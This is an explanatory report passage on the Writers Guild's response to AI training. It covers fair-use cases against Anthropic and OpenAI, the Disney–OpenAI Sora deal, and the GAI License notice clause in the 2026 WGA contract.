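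When a model's output copies a protected work, the developer can't rely on the training rulings alone. Alsup's decision didn't address such copying because the authors had not accused Anthropic's model, Claude, of reproducing their books for users. In a case over song lyrics that does raise the issue, Anthropic asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that training on lyrics was fair use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she heard arguments on October 21, 2026, but did not decide. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee suggested "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue.

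Screenwriters have a similar problem with output that mixes new and existing material. A chatbot that writes a new "Leverage" plot with the show's characters has used material that copyright may protect, even though it hasn't copied an episode.

### The Guild's briefs against OpenAI

The Writers Guild's most important court filings are in a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild and The New York Times brought two of the cases in 2023. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training is fair use, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

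The federal government had just filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) says the brief appears to be the government's first in an AI training case and has only advisory weight. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains in *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* that the government wants courts to judge training separately from what a model shows the public. This would help OpenAI a great deal, because nobody outside the company sees the copies it makes for training. The United States (2026) also argued that restricting language models would hold back creative and scientific progress. OpenAI had asked for much the same thing in its comment on the Action Plan.

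The Guild joined two briefs on the other side. On October 29, 2026, the WGAW and WGAE filed one jointly with SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild and the American Federation of Musicians. WGA West says the brief describes the harm to union members, "whose scripts, programming and music" AI companies used for training without consent. Fischer (2026) reports in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* that the unions said they were defending the livelihoods of more than 250,000 workers. The next day, both Guild bodies joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others in a brief about what the case could mean for other rightsholders.

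Unlike a publisher, the unions can tell the court about writers losing work, but lost employment is not obviously harm to the market for a copyrighted work. Their argument about lost residuals, which SAG-AFTRA had made to the Copyright Office in 2023, is stronger. The case is about newspapers and books, so a win for the plaintiffs would help screenwriters only if Stein's reasoning also applied to scripts.

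Licensing came up repeatedly in the briefs on the plaintiffs' side, according to Fischer. The Copyright Alliance argues that a market in AI training licenses already exists, so free copying measurably damages it. OpenAI and other companies answer that licensing would be too cumbersome. Sag, who filed in support of neither party, calls licensing "at internet scale" impossible. He adds that a few deals don't prove a general market exists, because some companies pay for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit. He also considers market dilution too speculative and too collective a harm for copyright, which protects individual works. The digital rights group EFF warns that an attack on training endangers the freedom to learn from existing works, though the Copyright Office had already rejected the analogy between AI training and human learning.

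Sag's point about dilution is the hardest for the unions to answer, because their complaint is collective. They also lack good evidence. According to Albanese's *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), in October 2026 Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose the motion to strike the study.

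Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs filed by the October 30 deadline: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 neutral. Midjourney and the AI video company Runway supported OpenAI. The filmmaker Ken Burns, whose documentaries are in the OpenSubtitles data, supported the plaintiffs. By November 24 the parties had finished their written arguments, but the court had not set a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

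### Disclosure laws and the European Union

The Guild has supported bills that would force AI developers to disclose what they trained on, which copyright owners need to know before they can sue over training. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in Congress in April 2024, would have required developers to disclose all the copyrighted works in their training data. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. California's Assembly Bill 412, introduced in February 2025, would make developers tell copyright owners how they had used the owners' materials. WGA West's November 2026 list mentions the Guild's letter of support for the bill but doesn't report that the bill became law.

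Both bills are most useful to copyright owners, usually studios in film and television. The WGAE has also endorsed the TRAIN Act, a federal bill that would do more for some writers. It would let rightsholders subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer copied their work, and the WGAE says this would include writers with separated rights. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise.

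The Guild has also lobbied the European Union, where OpenAI and Google both do business. It answered an EU consultation on general-purpose AI in September 2024 and another on copyright and generative AI in November 2026. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It allows commercial text and data mining of material that a company can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. For an American film or series, the studio will usually hold the right to opt out.

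## Licensing scripts for training: the Disney deal and the 2026 contract

On December 11, 2025, exactly a year after the Guild told the studios to sue AI companies, Disney announced that it would license its characters to an AI company. The day before, it had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter over Google's AI products. Disney was willing to do business with an AI company that asked for permission, and the Guild now had to ask what its members would get from such a deal.

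### Disney's deal with OpenAI

Disney said the agreement would run for three years. People using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could make short videos with more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. Disney+ would stream a selection of the videos. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants (rights to buy more shares later) and become a major customer. The companies still had to negotiate the definitive agreements.

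Disney's announcement doesn't mention training, but *Disney Signs $1 Billion OpenAI Deal, Licenses 200+ Characters To Sora Platform*, a local news brief from WDEF, reports that the deal prohibited OpenAI from training on Disney content. That fits the view of Matthew Sag, the law professor who later filed a neutral brief in the OpenAI case. He told Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*, that AI companies were paying for the right to show characters like Darth Vader, not for the right to train. He thought their case for training without a license was already "very strong."

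The Guild answered the same day with WGA East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), a joint statement to members from the WGAE's council and the WGAW's board. Mulroney signed it as the WGAW's president. The signers wrote that companies including OpenAI had "stolen vast libraries of works" to train their systems, and that Disney's deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work." They approved of the letter to Google and said they would meet with Disney to find out how much the users' videos would draw on members' writing.

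If OpenAI had already trained Sora on Disney's films, as the Guild believed, a ban on future training would have come too late to matter. OpenAI would have bought permission only to show what its model could already make. But the statement includes no evidence of what Sora was trained on.

Actors did better than writers in the deal, which excluded performers' likenesses and voices. This was a key demand of SAG-AFTRA, which had met with both companies about the terms, according to TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns*. The Guild was still planning to ask Disney about the terms after the announcement. Actors have some legal control over the use of their own faces, but writers usually have none over a character they invented for a studio.

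OpenAI had obtained the copyright owner's consent and offered something in return, as critics of unlicensed AI want developers to do. But that owner was Disney, which announced no payment to writers. The deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Even a promised share for writers might therefore have been hard to calculate.

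The partnership lasted little more than three months. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI meant to bring the product back, but its return wouldn't by itself restore Disney's license.

### Could AI companies license enough text?

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 open letter to the White House, told TheWrap that he was intrigued by a system modeled on Spotify. Under such a system, AI companies would pay creators each time their work contributed to an answer, much as streaming services pay musicians each time someone plays a song. The director Ángel Manuel Soto liked the idea too.

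This could work for a product like Sora, because the company can count how often users ask for videos of Darth Vader. It's much harder for a language model, because the finished model contains no record of which scripts influenced a particular line of dialogue.

Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA wants a simpler system. "We should be paid for what went in, not for every output," he said, according to RightsTech. A developer would then need only a list of the works it trained on, which the disclosure bills the Guild supports would require.

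Sag's objection applies to both systems. He told Roytburg that licensing enough text for a language model "would take a billion" deals, but a developer with the right partners could build an image or video model entirely from licensed material.

Some owners of text have made deals anyway. The New York Post licensed its material to OpenAI in 2024, and The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while it was suing OpenAI. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training license, which each author could refuse. These deals don't refute Sag, because each covers a collection with a single owner or a publisher acting as an intermediary, and most text on the web has neither. They also give Gordon-Levitt little support, because a flat fee per title is closer to what Ulvaeus wants.

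Film and television scripts, though, are more like Sag's video example than his text example. A few studios own a large share of the best-known ones, so a developer could license many scripts with a handful of contracts. Anthropic's settlement with authors, which covered roughly 500,000 books, also suggests that one agreement can pay for a lot of writing, although it settled piracy claims and wasn't a license. An AI company can still argue that fair use makes a license unnecessary, but the number of owners is a weak excuse for not paying for studio scripts.

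### What the Guild asked for in 2026

The contract from the 2023 strike was due to expire on May 1, 2026. Ten days before talks began in March, more than 97% of the members who voted approved a bargaining agenda that included the aim to "expand the MBA's AI protections," according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Approve Bargaining Agenda That Addresses Pay, Health Care and AI*.

John August, by then co-chair of the negotiating committee, explained the aim in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. He said that the 2023 protections had held up and that the studios were not using scripts to generate replacements for writers. He conceded that "clearly, the companies own the copyrights," but argued that the MBA normally gives writers a share when a studio makes money from something derived from their work. The Guild therefore wanted "some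 payment for training and AI outputs based on our work."

This argument is stronger at the bargaining table than the charge of theft. It doesn't depend on who owns the script or how courts rule on fair use, because it treats a training license as another kind of reuse, like a rerun. The details would have been difficult to work out, because a residual goes to the credited writers of one program, while a training license might cover thousands of scripts for a single price, and someone would have to decide how to divide the money.

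August expected the studios to say, as they had in 2023, that it was too early. He told Davies, in *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*, that the Guild would be skeptical after seeing how DVDs and the internet had changed writers' pay. He cited the Sora deal as evidence that the studios meant to make money by licensing their material for AI.

Mulroney told Davies for the same article that members were "willing to fight for what we need." She said she hoped the studios had learned from 2023 that a quick, fair deal was better for everybody. None of her remarks in the article concern AI.

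A more urgent problem for the Guild was its health plan, which was on pace to use up its reserves within three years, according to TheWrap's *WGA's Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage*. Medical costs were rising, and fewer writers were working and generating contributions.

The Guild and the studios signed a memorandum of agreement dated April 4. The studios agreed to tell the Guild about certain training licenses but did not agree to pay writers for training. Quartz noted the lack of payment and called AI "an afterthought" in the deal. TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reports that the Guild had concluded that AI's advances since 2023 largely didn't require changes to the existing protections.

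### The GAI License clause

The memorandum, which WGA (2026) published in full, adds paragraph G.2 to Article 72. A company that grants a "GAI License" must notify the Guild in writing and, if the Guild asks, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any," under appropriate confidentiality agreements.

A license counts as a GAI License only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The company grants it to a third party with which it is not affiliated.
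2. It provides for compensation to the company.
3. It covers the use of literary material to which the MBA applies.
4. The use is to train a generative AI system that is "public-facing" and "commercially available."
5. The purpose is to create new outputs.

The Guild can't veto such a license. The paragraph sets no deadline for the notice, and the duty arises when the company "grants" the license, so the Guild may hear about it only after the company has signed. The notice goes to the Guild, not to the writers of the scripts. The words "if any" mean writers may get nothing, and the company has to discuss the matter but doesn't have to agree to anything.

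The third condition could cause the most trouble. The WGA's summary for members describes the new terms as covering "writers' scripts or the produced projects based on those scripts," but G.2 mentions only literary material. The difference matters because an AI company may want finished episodes more than scripts, particularly for a video model. The Guild could argue that anyone who trains on an episode also trains on the script's dialogue. A studio could answer that the contract has a separate term for a finished work, "motion picture," and uses it in the paragraph just before G.2. The summary won't settle this, because it states that the memorandum controls if the two differ.

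It is also unclear whether G.2 covers older scripts. Under Article 2 of the contract, some terms, including those on "rights in material," apply only to scripts written under deals made on or after May 2, 2026. A studio might argue that its back catalog is therefore not "covered by this Agreement" under G.2. The Guild could reply that a duty to notify the union isn't a right in the material. But the parties expressly extended the new streaming bonus to scripts written under an earlier contract, and they put no such wording in G.2. Under the studio's reading, G.2 would exclude most of the scripts that an AI company would want to license over the next few years.

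### How the clause would work in practice

| Arrangement | Must the studio notify the Guild? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A studio licenses new scripts to an unaffiliated AI company, for a fee, to train a public chatbot that writes text | Yes | It meets all five conditions |
| The same deal, but for the studio's library of older scripts | Probably, though a studio could dispute it | The scripts may predate the contract |
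| The same deal, but for finished films only | Unclear | The clause covers literary material |
| A studio trains its own model on its scripts for internal use | No | It grants no license to an outsider, and the public can't use the model |
| A studio licenses scripts to an AI company owned by the same parent | No | The two are affiliated |
| An AI company copies scripts from the internet without asking | No | Nobody has granted a license |

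Under the affiliate exception, Amazon MGM Studios could license scripts to another Amazon business without triggering the clause, even if that business sold a chatbot to the public. A license to Anthropic, in which Amazon is an investor, would be harder to classify because G.2 doesn't define "affiliated."

The Disney deal with OpenAI probably would not have qualified under G.2 either, although it was the Guild's main example of why it needed a new rule. OpenAI was an outside company with a public product, and warrants could count as compensation. But G.2 applies only to licenses to train, and if the deal prohibited training, it was a license to show characters. August had asked for payment on both training and outputs, but the clause doesn't require even notice for a license that covers only outputs.

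A more recent deal suggests another gap in the notice requirement. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reports that on November 9, 2026, Disney announced a multi-year partnership with the software company Adobe to develop generative models tailored to its properties. The models learn from material such as character attributes, environments and visual styles. Disney's theme-park designers already use one that turns sketches into images. Although Adobe is an outside company, the models are proprietary and built for Disney's work, not a general Adobe product. If that is the whole arrangement, Disney owes the Guild no notice under G.2, whether or not any scripts go into the models.

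The Guild can still raise the subject at the twice-yearly meetings that the 2023 contract provides for. Paragraph G preserves the Guild's right under federal labor law to seek information it needs to enforce Article 72. That right might help the Guild learn about an in-house model, but it wouldn't entitle writers to money.

The clause also can do nothing about scraping, which is what Mulroney meant when she accused AI companies of "stealing" members' work. It gives the Guild a small role in licenses that studios choose to sell. It might become more valuable if the courts reject fair use for training, because AI companies would then have to buy many more licenses. If the courts accept fair use, a company that already has copies of the scripts will have little reason to buy a license.

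### Ratification

On April 24, the WGA announced that members had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% (WGA, 2026). Mulroney said in the announcement that, despite a shrinking industry and "runaway healthcare cost inflation," writers had won a contract that "returns our Health Fund to a sustainable path" and builds on the gains of the 2023 strike. She didn't mention AI, and Tom Fontana, the WGAE's president, said only that the two unions would monitor industry trends around streaming and AI.

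Her emphasis matches where the money went. The studios agreed to raise their health contributions from 13% of writers' covered earnings to 16.25% immediately and 16.75% a year later. The Guild expected these increases, together with higher caps on the earnings that count, to bring in $280 million of new company money over the contract. Members agreed to pay more themselves and to meet a higher earnings threshold for coverage.

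The Guild also accepted a contract that runs for four years instead of the usual three, until May 1, 2030. The memorandum lists the longer term as the producers' first proposal. In its answers to members' questions, the WGA said its negotiators accepted it to get the health increases. As a result, the Guild's next regular chance to demand payment for AI training comes a year later than it would have under a three-year contract.

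The studios haven't publicly explained why they refused to pay for training. When members ratified the deal, the AMPTP praised its "historic investments" in the health plan and its "important safeguards" for writers' work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives wanted to keep the right to train their own AI tools on scripts, partly because they understood technology companies were already doing so. The studios may also have been reluctant to promise writers a share of a market whose size depends on pending lawsuits.

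The result doesn't show how members felt about the AI terms, because they voted on the whole contract at once. The sharpest published criticism came from outside the Guild's leadership. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, objected that the deal let studios use scripts for training "through union-approved deals" without giving individual writers a right to refuse. Writers do lack that right, but studios don't need the Guild's approval either, so the terms are less favorable to writers than WSWS claimed. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* more accurately described licensing scripts for training as "slightly more onerous" than before.

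Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, reads the terms more generously, as a move toward transparency about training data. That reading seems fair but limited. Before 2026, a studio could have sold a training license with no specific duty to tell the Guild. A union that knows about a license can at least publicize its objections, if the confidentiality terms allow, or use the price as evidence in the next negotiation.

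### Since the contract took effect

No studio is publicly known to have given notice of a GAI License. WGA West mentions none on its AI page, updated on November 13, 2026, but a studio could have sold a license and given notice privately. On the same page, WGA West describes the clause more loosely than the contract does, saying that the written notice itself includes "any remuneration for writers." Under the contract, remuneration comes up only at the meeting, if the Guild requests that meeting.

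Mulroney doesn't appear to have made a public statement of her own about AI training since ratification. Her clearest personal remark is still the one she made to the Los Angeles Times in 2025, and the strongest later statement with her name on it is the joint one about Disney and OpenAI.

In October 2026 the WGAE partnered with Cloak, whose software is meant to make scripts unreadable to AI models. Even if the software works as intended, it can protect only the copies treated with it. It can't remove a script from a data set that a developer already has, and it wouldn't stop anyone from extracting the dialogue from a finished episode, as OpenSubtitles users do. It could be more useful for an unsold script that a writer sends out by email.
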